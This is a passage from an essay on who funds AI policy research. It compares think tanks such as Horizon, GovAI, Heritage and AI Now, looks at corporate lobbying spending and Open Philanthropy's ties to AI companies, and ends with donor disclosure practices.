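Organisations with other views also hire people to work on AI. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has taken Horizon fellows. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Besides Moskovitz, Horizon's donors have included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Foundation for American Innovation, which Dean Ball joined after leaving the White House, has published work by a GovAI researcher and hired from among GovAI's fellows.

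People who care most about civil rights or workers have other possible employers, including the AI Now Institute, and may soon have more. *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026), published by Granted AI, a company that sells fundraising software, describes a coalition called Current AI, led by the MacArthur Foundation, with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It recommends this and a related fund to groups working on AI ethics and digital rights. The coalition may miss its target, and much of the money may go to projects other than policy research, but even the initial sum is many times larger than all the grants in the table above.

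This is strong evidence that no single donor decides who may work on AI policy. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that particular think tanks hire people with similar outlooks, since Heritage and AI Now presumably do that too. An applicant whom GovAI rejects for focusing on different risks can apply elsewhere, but an official who takes advice only from GovAI and like-minded groups may never hear that applicant's views.

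### Money from AI companies

Technology companies have a more direct interest in policy than any foundation. Nvidia sells more chips if chip controls are loosened, whereas Moskovitz gains nothing obvious from funding a study of those controls. Companies also have more to spend. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is more than twice what Horizon's recorded funders gave it over three years.

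The same questions apply to corporate and foundation donors: what the donor stands to gain, whether it can choose the staff or change the findings, and whether readers can find out who paid. A foundation can fail these tests too. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anyone who would question a Google-funded study of AI regulation should at least want to know about these ties before reading one funded by Open Philanthropy.

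A company can also influence researchers without funding them. GovAI names no AI company among its 2025 donors, but it advises AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its fellows go on to work for them. A researcher who hopes to join Google DeepMind next year has a reason to soften any criticism of it now, even at a think tank that bans corporate donations.

Think tanks and their funders differ in how much they disclose about grants and donations. Coefficient Giving publishes the amount of each grant, while GovAI's annual report names its main donors without saying how much they gave. Horizon has a written rule on donors' motives, but nearly half of the grants in its tax filings came through intermediaries that don't have to name the original donors. A job applicant can ask for details the public doesn't get, such as which grant pays for the post, when it ends, and whether the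 donor sees drafts before publication. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that researchers publish enough of their underlying work for outsiders to check it, a safeguard that works whoever the donor is. RAND did something like this in its study of model weights when it printed the experts' disagreements beside its own advice.
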